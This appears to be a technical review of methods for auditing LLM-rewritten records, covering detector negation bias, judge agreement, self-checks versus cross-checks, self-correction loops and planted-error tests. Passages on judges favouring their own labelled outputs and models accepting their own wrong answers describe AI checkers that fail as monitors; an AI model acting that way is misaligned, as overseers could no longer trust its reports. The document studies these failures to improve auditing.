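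The largest part has 1,200 pairs from question answering, dialogue and summaries. Half the texts are faithful and half are hallucinated, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, negated text | Negated hallucinations caught | Negated faithful texts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 49% | 84% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74% | 51% | 70% | 31% |
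| Mistral 7B | 63% | 51% | 96% | 7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 58% | 42% | 78% | 6% |

The models labeled most texts containing "not" as hallucinated, regardless of whether they were faithful. Mistral correctly classified only 39 of 600 faithful texts. A detector like this would flag most of the correct negative statements in a set of patient descriptions. Adding examples to the prompt or asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help. Seo and colleagues also report that correct "faithful" verdicts fell by about 75% after negation, but their counts for the original texts don't match their accuracy figures, so that number is less certain than the results in the table.

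The effect is probably smaller for records. All four models are small, and three date from 2023 or 2024. Seo and colleagues also made the faithful negated texts by adding "not" to false statements, which may make the detectors look worse than they are. If a source gives a singer's birthplace as Leeds and the false statement was "born in Rome", "not born in Rome" follows from the source. But if the false statement was about an invented prize, a source that never mentions prizes doesn't support "did not win the prize", and a strict detector would be right to reject it. In a record, `diabetes: false` directly supports "does not have diabetes".

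Models may also lean towards "false" when the text has no added "not". In Song, Yu and Yoon (2024), in *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, three models received a passage and a statement and had to decide whether the statement was true according to the passage. The researchers built a true and a false statement from each of 2,290 yes/no questions by giving either the right or the wrong answer. Leaving aside replies of "unknown", the models made these errors:

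| Model | True statements called false | False statements called true |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 47% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 26% | 18% |

The models still leaned toward "no" when they answered the original questions. GPT-4 gave a wrong "no" 324 times and a wrong "yes" 93 times. Song and colleagues also had each model rephrase the passage and the statement before judging the statement. This lowered GPT-3.5's rate of rejecting true statements to 38% but raised GPT-4's to 45%. They noticed that GPT-4 sometimes failed to extract any facts from the passage, which resembles changing "not recorded" to "no" when rewriting a record.

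The questions in this experiment require several steps of reasoning, and the models date from 2023. The tendency was weaker on a second, easier set of questions, so it is probably weaker still when a model only has to look up a field.

The effect of a tendency to answer "no" depends on how the audit works. If the detector judges whether each sentence is true to the record, the tendency causes false alarms. In an audit like MediTab's, which compares a checker's answers about the text with the record, it can hide errors. Suppose the record has diabetes as false but the text says the patient has it. The checker should answer "yes" to "Does the patient have diabetes?", which would expose the error. If it answers "no", its answer matches the record and the error goes undetected.

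### How well do judges agree with people?

Kochelka and colleagues compared several judges with human scores. They scored 540 of their model-written texts by hand and used them to improve the judge's prompt. They then scored another 108 texts that they had not used to improve the prompt. They measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

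| Judge | Agreement, 540 tuning texts | Agreement, 108 new texts | Same score as the human, new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 48.1% |

The first four judges are too close to rank on 108 texts with one human score each. DeepSeek is clearly worse, although the researchers had used it to develop the prompt. They had probably fitted the prompt to the 540 texts, and the improvement didn't carry over to new ones.

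On the tuning texts, 81% of DeepSeek's scores were within one point of the human score on a five-point scale, which would not have raised much suspicion. Yet in the main experiment, DeepSeek made the loss of faithfulness on false input facts look three to four times as large as Kimi did. A judge's mistakes that affect one kind of input more than another don't cancel out in an average the way random mistakes tend to, and they can look like a property of the models that wrote the texts. A judge that is slightly too harsh on denials would likewise make a model seem bad at writing them.

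Kochelka and colleagues also checked how stable the judges are. When they ran each judge twice with the same prompt on the 540 texts, DeepSeek changed 11.1% of its scores and Kimi changed 8.9%. Telling the judges which inputs were true, altered or fictional changed 23.5% of DeepSeek's scores and lowered its agreement with people from 0.592 to 0.499, but hardly changed Kimi's agreement.

The agreement figures don't directly measure what share of faulty records a model would catch. The researchers deliberately sampled many poor texts, including some in the wrong language, and such failures are easier to spot than a changed number.

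### An audit of the detector's own flags

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, reviewed every flag from a model-run checker by hand, whereas most studies of such checking take the checker's verdicts as correct. They studied question answering, not record rewriting. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory, and a program split each answer into single claims. For each claim about the guidelines, the program retrieved five passages from the official text, and GPT-4.1-mini decided whether they supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. The researchers ran each of four retrieval methods three times.

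GPT-4.1-mini flagged 606 claims as refuted on the first pass. (A claim counts again each time a run or retrieval method flags it.)

| What the flag turned out to be | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that contradicts the guidelines | 284 | 47% |
| Mistake by the checker | 235 | 39% |
| Claim that is correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| Claim that follows a different version of the guidelines | 37 | 6% |

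Fewer than half of the checker's flags were real hallucinations, so trusting the checker would have meant reporting about twice as many hallucinations as there were.

The checker was also inconsistent between runs. The 284 flags covered 59 distinct errors. A single run found 36 to 41% of these errors, and three runs together found 71 to 80%. These figures are too high, because the 59 include only errors that at least one run flagged.

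To estimate how many errors the checker had missed altogether, a doctor reviewed 100 claims it had accepted, without knowing its verdicts. Five were wrong. Masimov and colleagues adjusted for how they had picked the claims and estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong. The checker had accepted 14,274 claims, so this implies about 450 wrong ones, more than the checker caught. The number is very uncertain, with a range from 95 to 963.

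When all four retrieval methods flagged the same claim, it was a real hallucination 56% of the time, compared with 26% when only one did. Accepted claims were wrong more often when a second model disputed them (three of 11) than when it did not (two of 89).

A record should be easier to check than a medical guideline. The whole record fits into the prompt, so nobody has to retrieve the right passage, and comparing a field with a sentence requires less interpretation than applying a guideline to a patient. But numbers were the most common source of error with the guidelines too. Of the 59 errors, 25 were wrong doses, cut-offs or other thresholds, and only six cited the guidelines for something they don't contain.

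### Is it worse to check one's own text?

A self-check could be worse than a cross-check for two reasons. The model might favour a text because it wrote it, or it might have the same blind spot when checking the text as when writing it.

Favouritism is hard to measure because a model that gives its own texts higher scores may have written better ones. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores with reference judgments of the texts' quality. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story requirements that models had picked from a shared pool, so there was no writing style to recognise.

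When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, they slightly disfavoured their own. When a label named the author, they gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, even if the label was false. The task had no right answers, so it didn't directly test how well models find errors, but the results suggest leaving the author's name out of the prompt as a simple precaution.

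A blind spot shared by the model that writes an answer and the model that checks it is more serious, because hiding the author doesn't remove it. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had produced them. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than the others', even after the researchers accounted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were.

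The odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own as when it was another model's. A model that accepted half of the other models' errors would therefore accept 70 to 90% of its own. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their first answers, 79% of the wrong answers came back the same or nearly the same. Sticking to an earlier answer can't explain this repetition, so the models were mostly misreading the image in the same way again.

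These models also had the opposite bias from those in the negation studies, accepting 71% of their wrong answers. The direction of a detector's bias therefore depends on the task and the material. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) suggests one reason. When researchers replaced a model's answer with a wrong one, the model changed it in 99% of cases if the replacement was unrelated to the question, but in only 75% if it was plausible.

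A different model can miss the same errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested models as checkers of difficult mathematical proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worst at finding errors in Gemini's proofs, so Gemini may have done badly on its own proofs because their errors were hard to find, not because it was checking its own work. Models also tend to make the same mistakes. A 2025 analysis by Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

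Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared self-checks with cross-checks. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then had Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models review them. Overall, GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than Claude in a fresh session. The smaller Gemini model, a weaker checker, was no better than Claude either.

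The two strongest reviewers, Claude and GPT-5.4, found partly different errors. One review from each found 56.7% of the planted errors in total, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining the two models.

This experiment may overstate how well self-checks work. The errors were planted, so Claude wasn't looking for its own mistakes, and the experiment had little chance of revealing errors that Claude both makes and overlooks. The records of Claude's reviews are also less reliable than the other records. Song excluded one run of an ordinary self-review because its findings might not have been the model's unedited output.

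The cardiology study includes a self-check on real errors, although the paper doesn't describe it as one. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers and later re-examined the claims that GPT-4.1-mini had flagged in them. Given the guideline passages, it agreed that 234 of the 284 real hallucinations (82%) were wrong, so a model can evidently recognise most of these mistakes when it has the source. But GPT-4.1-mini had already caught all 284, so they were probably easier than average to detect. GPT-5.4 also wrongly rejected 113 of the 235 correct claims that GPT-4.1-mini had flagged by mistake. Both models had read the same passages, so a misleading passage could lead them to the same error.

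### The case for checking one field at a time

There is good reason to expect even a self-check to work for rewritten records. A model writing a paragraph from 40 fields has to order and connect them all while keeping every value intact, but when checking the paragraph it can take one field at a time, such as `diabetes: false`, and only has to find the matching statement. Many errors may be slips in a long task rather than signs that the model can't read the field.

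Jin and colleagues illustrate the same idea with equations. Solving an equation can take many steps, but checking a solution may only require substituting it back in. This advantage disappeared for medical images, because the checker had to interpret the image again, which was the hard part of the original task. Checking text against a record is closer to checking an equation, because the record already contains the correct value as text.

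Their experiments also support narrow checks. In one, the model reduced the question to a single visible difference between its accepted answer and an alternative. A fresh run then described what the image showed without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule decided whether the original answer stood. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had previously accepted, but also rejected 12.1% of the correct ones. MediTab's audit is similar in that its checker never sees the recorded value, so that value can't influence the checker's answer.

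Results from other tasks are mixed. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that self-checks clearly improved several models' confidence estimates on school science questions but were unstable elsewhere. The paper suggests, without testing it, that a model may notice when its reasoning is shaky but still miss that a fluent answer is false.

None of these experiments compares a self-check with a cross-check on rewritten records. A self-check of each field is probably nearly as good as a cross-check by an equally strong model at catching slips, such as 3.5 cm instead of 2.5 cm. A self-check is much less likely to catch a misreading. If a model writes "no allergy to penicillin" because it takes null to mean "no", it will probably read the null the same way when it checks the sentence, and so miss the error.

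A second model may not catch this error. Some of the models that wrote the restaurant overviews often read null as "no", so one of them could have missed the same mistake in another's overview. Defining null in the checker's prompt, as Niu and colleagues did for their detectors, addresses the cause and helps whichever model does the checking.

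## Does asking a model to correct its text remove the errors?

Once a detector has flagged an error, someone still has to change the text, and most systems leave this to a model. There are three common kinds of correction loop, which differ in what the model learns between its first version and its second:

- In an **unaided review**, the model gets its own text back with a request such as "review and improve your answer". The record may still be in the prompt, but the model learns nothing new.
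- In **self-questioning**, the model answers separate questions about the facts, such as whether the patient has diabetes, and revises its text to fit the answers.
- With an **outside signal**, something other than the model's own opinion shows where the text is wrong. For example, a program might report that the tumour size is 2.5 in the record and 3.5 in the text.

MediTab's loop, which raised the average audit score from 0.48 to 0.66, uses an outside signal.

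### Early hopes and a setback

*Self-Refine* (2023) is the best-known form of unaided review. One model writes an answer, then repeatedly comments on it and revises it until a stopping condition is met. The gains were largest on tasks where quality is a matter of preference. In the results that *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reprints, GPT-4's score for dialogue responses rose from 25.4 to 74.6, while gains on reasoning tasks were smaller.

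*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method in which a model questions its own text. Llama 65B wrote short biographies, drew up questions about its claims, answered each question without seeing the biography, and then revised the text. The share of facts that an automatic checker could confirm rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, but the average number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. On average, each biography therefore had roughly 3.5 unconfirmed facts instead of 7.3, and 8.8 confirmed facts instead of 9.3. The method worked mainly by removing claims, which in a rewritten record causes an omission whenever the removed claim is correct.

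Open questions gave slightly better results than yes/no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever claim a yes/no question contained. For a yes/no field, "What does the record show about diabetes?" may therefore be safer than "Does she have diabetes?"

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 became less accurate when it reviewed its own answers without help. It solved 95.5% of a set of school maths problems at first, 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. Its score rose to 97.5% only when the researchers used the correct answers to decide when it should stop revising.

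They also repeated a *Self-Refine* experiment that resembles record rewriting, in which the text has to include every concept on a list. With the original prompts, correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. A clearer first prompt scored 81.8 without correction, and adding correction lowered the score to 75.1. An instruction such as "mention every field" therefore belongs in the first prompt rather than in a later request for improvements.

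The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier work in which prompted models successfully corrected themselves in general tasks using only their own feedback. Correction worked well where reliable outside feedback was available.

### When a review does more harm than good

A simple formula explains why a good model can get worse by checking its work. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, use it to predict accuracy over several rounds. Let $a$ be the share of statements that are correct before a round, $c$ the chance that a correct statement stays correct, and $r$ the chance that the model repairs a wrong one. Accuracy after the round is

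$$a' = ac+(1-a)r.$$

If a model gets 99% of fields right, and its review keeps 99% of the correct statements and repairs half of the wrong ones, accuracy falls to $a' = 0.99\times0.99+0.01\times0.5 \approx 0.985$. In a thousand records with 40 fields each, 400 of the 40,000 statements are wrong at first. The review repairs 200 of them but spoils 396 correct ones, leaving 596 errors.

A review helps only if it repairs more than it spoils, which means $(1-a)r > a(1-c)$, or

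$$\frac{r}{1-c} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

At 99% accuracy, asking for corrections helps only if the model is more than 99 times as likely to repair a wrong statement as to spoil a correct one. If it repairs half of the errors, it must spoil fewer than about one correct statement in 200. At 50% accuracy, it only has to be more likely to repair a wrong statement than to spoil a correct one, so weak models have much more to gain.

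If $c$ and $r$ stay the same in every round, accuracy approaches $r/(1-c+r)$ wherever it started. In the example this limit is about 0.980. It is also the break-even point, since a review raises accuracy that is below it and lowers accuracy that is above it. Yang and colleagues tested the theory over five rounds of unaided review with eight models on eight datasets, and the predicted curves closely matched the measured ones. If a perfect checker protects every correct statement, $c$ is 1 and the predicted limit is 100%. Actual accuracy will stay below that if there are errors the model can never repair, such as a null it always reads as "no".

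In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) measured both rates for open models. The break-even column below comes from applying the formula to Zhang's counts.

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Correct answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Change in points | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | +25.5 | 65% |
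| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, causal reasoning | 64.2% | 3.4% | 26.5% | +7.3 | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, school maths | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | +6.5 | 92% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, questions about a passage | 85.8% | 1.4% | 20.7% | +1.7 | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, questions about a passage | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | −1.1 | 87% |

At these rates, all five models would damage a text that was already 99% correct. They would probably make fewer correct statements wrong in a rewritten record, because a copied age is less open to doubt than an answer to a hard question. Still, unaided review lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests of answering questions about a passage, which is the closest of Zhang's tasks to checking a text against a source. Zhang also tried five instructions with 11 models on that task, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral wording lowered it least, and wordings that pushed the model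 to change its answer lowered it more.

### Newer models

Newer models can still introduce almost as many errors as they fix when they review their own answers. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models can tell when errors in a simulation undermine a recommendation based on it. When reviewing its choices, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 wrong ones and changed 10 correct ones to wrong. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 wrong, a net gain of only two.

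The chance of repair may also fall as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors in its tests were calculation slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. GPT-3.5 eventually corrected 68% of its errors and DeepSeek only 20%. The paper's explanation is that stronger models make fewer errors, but a larger share of them come from misunderstanding the problem. Misreading a null is this kind of error.

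Models are also less likely to correct an error in their own text than in someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. On average, 14 open models were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own text. For Claude Sonnet 4, the gap was 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed most of the gap in the open models.

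Pasting the text into a new prompt as if someone else had written it would probably help less than tests with planted errors suggest. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

### Why records are a favourable case

Huang and colleagues objected to using correct answers in a correction loop because anyone who has the answers doesn't need the model. The objection doesn't apply to records, which contain the correct values from the start.

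Records are also easy to check field by field. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found that unaided review works best when answers are easy to check. In one test, models had to find true/false values that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but easy to check. Review raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and made none of its correct answers wrong. Across five models, review turned at most 2.1% of all answers on this test from right to wrong, compared with up to 13.25% on broader tests of reasoning and knowledge.

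This is encouraging, but the test is too small to show that $c$ is high enough for records. The published percentages suggest a test set of 234 formulas, of which Claude Haiku solved about 177 at the first attempt. If self-correction made 1% of correct answers wrong, there would still be a 17% chance of seeing no such errors among 177 answers.

The most relevant experiment comes from Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*. They trained a small model to compare a set of triples with a text and list what the text omits, adds or gets wrong. Another model then used this list to revise the text. They compared this method with *Self-Refine*, in which the revising model relies on its own feedback.

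They tested both on writing text from triples and on the reverse task, extracting triples from text. Extraction gives clearer results because each triple is either right or wrong. The table shows the F1 score after correction, which was 67.5 before it.

| Feedback | Rounds | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 1 | 58.3 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| The model's own | 3 | 55.0 | 57.9 | 58.7 |
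| Trained checker | 1 | 72.0 | 69.6 | 72.3 |
| Trained checker | 3 | 72.5 | 70.7 | 74.1 |

Unaided review made the triples worse in every case, and three rounds did more damage than one. The same models improved the triples when they had the checker's list. On a second dataset, where the same extraction system scored only 40.9 before review, three rounds of unaided review hardly changed the score. This fits the formula, since a poor first attempt has fewer correct triples for review to damage.

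For writing text, the checker's list made almost no difference. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues measured overlap with human-written texts using BLEU, a score based on shared wording. With Llama 3.1 8B as the reviser, three rounds of unaided review lowered the score from 53.8 to 47.3, while with the checker's list it was 53.9. They note that the first texts were already good and needed little repair. BLEU penalises harmless rewording, so the fall to 47.3 doesn't prove that the texts became less faithful.

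A checker's own mistakes reduce the benefit of correction. *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026) tested this on difficult arithmetic. With a perfect checker, its method repaired 46.6% of wrong answers and by definition left the correct ones alone. With a model as the checker, it repaired 38.6% of wrong answers and spoiled 4.5% of correct ones. At those rates, the method spoils more answers than it repairs if more than about 90% were correct to begin with.

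### Repairs that disturb other fields

When a model corrects one value by rewriting the whole paragraph, it can introduce an error into any of the other values. If a record has 40 fields and the model has a 0.1% chance of getting each of the other 39 wrong, about 4% of repairs will introduce a new error.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this kind of damage in real documents from 52 fields of work. They gave models pairs of opposite instructions, such as splitting an accounting ledger into files by category and then merging them again, so that a perfect editor would end up with the original. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had damaged 3% to 6% of the content after one pair and an average of 25% after ten.

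These edits are much harder than correcting a tumour size, and stronger models have appeared since, so the damage to a short patient text would be much smaller. But the errors Laban and colleagues found were sparse and severe, and anyone who checks only the corrected sentence could easily miss them.

Repeated rounds of correction increase the risk of making the text worse. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that early changes to free-text answers were often improvements, but later ones were mostly harmful as the models over-edited. A correction loop for records should therefore audit the whole text after each repair, keep the earlier version if the new one is worse, and stop as soon as the audit finds no mismatch.

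### Choosing among drafts

A system can avoid revision by generating several drafts and using a detector to choose one. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate as it repeatedly revised its answers to reasoning problems, whereas taking the majority answer from independent attempts improved accuracy. A majority vote doesn't work directly for prose because two paragraphs are rarely identical, but a detector can rank the drafts.

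In their experiment with 450 pairs of drafts, Niu and colleagues also tested a looser rule that always chooses a draft. They repeated the test with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows the share of chosen texts that contained a hallucination.

| Drafts by | Random choice | Draft with fewer flagged passages | Only drafts with no flags | Inputs without an unflagged draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B | 52.4% | 41.1% | 19.3% | 122 |
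| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 9.8% | 5.6% | 4.8% | 2 |

The fall to 19.3% comes mostly from setting difficult inputs aside. Under the strict rule, which excluded the 122 inputs without an unflagged draft, about 63 of 328 texts were faulty. When the system had to choose a draft for every input, about 185 of 450 were faulty. That is 122 more faulty texts, the same as the number of inputs added, so nearly all the drafts chosen for those inputs must have been faulty. Choosing between two drafts lowered the rate from 52.4% to 41.1%, and the detector correctly flagged most of the faulty texts that remained.

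Those rejected inputs need more drafts, a template or a person. More drafts help only if the errors vary from one draft to the next.

### Changing only the faulty sentence

A narrower repair changes only the unsupported claims. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared three ways to do this on 916 flagged texts from RAGTruth, 578 of them restaurant overviews. A program split each text into single claims, and a model checked each claim against the source. Depending on the method, the system then deleted the unsupported claims, replaced them with a passage from the source, or had a model rewrite them. The system accepted a replacement or rewrite only if the result contained no new numbers, dates or names and passed a second check.

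Deletion removed the most errors but kept only 64% of the text on average, compared with 80% for rewriting. In the restaurant overviews, one judge flagged hallucinations in 96.7% of the original texts, 62.8% after deletion and 74.2% after rewriting. The exact figures are unreliable, because this judge also flagged hallucinations in 74% of the texts that human annotators had marked as clean. All three judges ranked the correction methods in the same order, with deletion leaving the fewest hallucinations and rewriting the most.

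Replacing unsupported claims with source text sometimes went badly wrong. In one overview, the system replaced an unsupported claim about a restaurant's upscale ambience with a reviewer's complaint that the menu was "too scattered and overwhelming". The source supported the new sentence, but it was no longer about ambience.

The system also edited 83.5% of the texts the annotators had marked as clean. Only 40% of the claims the checker flagged overlapped with a passage the annotators had marked as containing an error. Narrow repairs limit, but don't prevent, the damage from each false alarm.

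*On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (2026) describes another narrow repair method, which corrects each faulty turn of a podcast script before the model writes the next one. This could also help with long patient texts, where an invented diabetes diagnosis in one sentence might lead to invented insulin treatment in the next.

When the source is a record, the program can replace a flagged sentence with a template sentence for the field that failed, such as "The patient does not have diabetes." This is safer than inserting a passage from the source. If the flag was a false alarm, the program replaces one correct sentence with another, and the only loss is in style.

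Suppose, using made-up rates, that a checker flags 80% of wrong statements and 2% of correct ones in the thousand records above, which start with 400 errors. If a model rewrites the flagged statements, repairing 90% of the wrong ones and spoiling 10% of the correct ones, about 190 errors remain. If templates replace the flagged statements instead, only the 80 errors that the checker missed remain, but nearly 800 correct sentences become stiffer.

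A sentence often covers several fields, as in "This 58-year-old woman with high blood pressure and diabetes is in the paclitaxel arm of the trial." To replace this sentence with templates, the program has to insert one for each of its five fields, or the repair will omit information. Invented content such as the lisinopril has no field, and so no template, so the program has to delete it.

Every sentence in the faulty patient text contains an error, so the repaired version would consist entirely of templates. In a text with one wrong field out of 40, nearly all of the model's prose would remain. None of these studies tested template replacement on rewritten records.

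## How can one set up an audit and know what it misses?

A good audit of rewritten records uses code wherever an exact comparison is possible, and a model only to read the text. People then check what the audit flags and some of what it passes, because the flags alone can't show how many errors the audit missed.

### Building the audit step by step

The easiest check is to have a program compare the numbers, dates and codes in the text with those in the record. The faulty patient text contains 58 and 3.5, while the record contains 58, 2.5 and 0, so the program flags 3.5 and lists 2.5 and 0 as missing. A missing number isn't always an error, since a faithful text can express the 0 as "none of her lymph nodes". The program also doesn't check whether a number belongs to the right field, so it would accept a text that swapped two values. Every field should therefore go on to the next step, even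 if its number appears in the text.

Different fields need different rules for what counts as a match. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) puts a rule next to each field in the schema definition. Identifiers must match exactly, amounts can differ by a margin such as 0.1%, and for free text a model decides whether two values mean the same thing. A program that compares values as numbers accepts 48 for 48.0 and rejects 49, which MediTab's edit distance could not do.

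Next, a model answers a question about every field, as in MediTab's audit, but with clearer wording, such as "According to this text, does the patient have diabetes?" For yes/no fields, it chooses between "yes", "no" and "not stated". The table shows what each answer means:

| Value in the record | Answer "yes" | Answer "no" | Answer "not stated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | correct | failed negation | omission |
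| false | failed negation | correct | omission |
| null | invented content | null written as "no" | no false claim |

This step catches the diabetes and the penicillin allergy in the faulty text. Asking a similar question about the number of positive lymph nodes catches the omission.

The last cell of the table covers both a text which states that the record doesn't show whether the patient is allergic to penicillin and a text that never mentions penicillin. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish these cases when they score extracted records, using "null" for a field explicitly left empty in the output and "MISSING" for a field absent from it. If a doctor needs to know that nobody recorded whether the patient is allergic, the audit needs a fourth answer, "stated as unknown", and should count a failure to mention the allergy as an omission.

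The comparison program must also distinguish between false, null and 0. In Python, a test such as `if value:` treats all three alike, so an audit built on it would skip the diabetes, penicillin allergy and lymph node entries.

The lisinopril is the only error left, and questions about fields won't find it. To catch it, a model has to split the text into single claims and match each one to a field. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) splits both the original note and the new one, to find omissions as well. When the source is a record, the questions about fields already cover omissions, so only the text needs splitting.

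The judge prompt in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* is a useful model for this search. It requires the judge to quote the exact words of each error and give a reason and an error type. A program can then check that the quoted words occur in the text. The prompt's worked example marks "popular" as something the data can't confirm.

The prompt should also make clear that reporting errors is the model's job. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), eight models played judges in court cases and received arguments with a planted error. They adopted the error in 2.9% of their rulings but pointed it out and corrected it in only 9%. The share of rulings that corrected the error rose to 25% when the prompt stated the models' duty to check.

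Finally, a person reviews the flagged texts and a random sample of unflagged ones. It is best to mix the two and hide which texts were flagged, because people tend to trust a machine's output. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

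### The round trip

An auditor can also have a model extract a whole record from the text, rather than ask it about each field, and use a program to compare that record with the original. This is called a round trip because the data go from record to text and back. The extracting model receives the text and the schema definition, but not the original values. From the faulty patient text, it should return `diabetes: true` and `tumour_size: 3.5`, and both would fail the comparison.

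The audit would still miss the lisinopril, because the schema has no field for it. An "other statements" field would give the model somewhere to put such claims. The schema should also allow "not stated" as a value. Otherwise, when the text omits a field whose value is "false", a model that fills every gap with "false" would match the record, and the audit would miss the omission.

Extraction also causes errors. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 5,000 text passages, each with a question and a schema to fill in. The best model, GLM-4.7, got 83.0% of the values right. GPT-5.4 produced output in the required format more than 99% of the time, but only 82.5% of its values were correct, so a check of the format alone would have found almost nothing wrong.

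These figures make extraction look worse than it would be for a rewritten record. Singh and colleagues required exact matches, so "United States" counted as wrong where the reference answer was "American". Many questions also required combining facts from different paragraphs, and the models ran with as little reasoning as possible. In samples that the researchers rechecked, about 3% of the reference answers still contained errors, which they then corrected.

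Even a much better extractor produces many false alarms. If it gets 99% of fields right, about a third of faithful 40-field texts will still show at least one mismatch.

Extraction can fail completely on records with very many fields. Ferguson and colleagues had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, extract data from seven company reports using a schema with 369 fields. None of the 42 attempts produced valid output. Twenty failed because of a stray comma, which a program could have removed, and in 19 the model returned nothing usable. Such failures are obvious, unlike a wrong value. The reports averaged 60 pages, so a paragraph about a patient would be far easier, but it still makes sense to extract a large set of fields in groups.

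The providers' own modes for enforcing a schema lowered the share of valid outputs across all the documents from 51% to 37%, partly because the providers rejected some of the schemas as too complex.

### Planting errors to measure what gets through

To find out what an audit misses, someone has to test it on errors whose location is already known. The usual method is to take texts that a person has confirmed as correct and insert errors. For records there is an easier way, which is to leave the text alone and change the record. Suppose the faithful patient text goes through the audit with one of these altered records:

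| Error to test | Change to the record | Why the text is now wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped negation | `diabetes` from false to true | It denies a recorded disease |
| Null written as "no" | `diabetes` from false to null | It gives an answer the record lacks |
| Added field | Delete `treatment_arm` | It names a drug that nothing supports |
| Dropped field | Add `smoker: true` | It doesn't mention smoking |
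| Altered number | `tumour_size` from 2.5 to 3.5 | It gives a different size |

The text still reads naturally, so the audit can't succeed by detecting a clumsy edit. When a field is added to or removed from the record, the schema definition has to change to match.

The audit should also check each text against its original record. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark for engineering calculations, counts a planted error as caught only if the judge flags the altered step and accepts the original step. Under this rule, a judge that flags everything scores zero instead of 100%.

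An audit needs separate results for each type of error, because they can differ greatly. In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026), one judge caught 90% of planted contradictions of a source but only 28% of badly written instructions. In *EngTrace*, code checks caught none of the planted conceptual errors, and the four model judges labelled at most about a third of them as errors.

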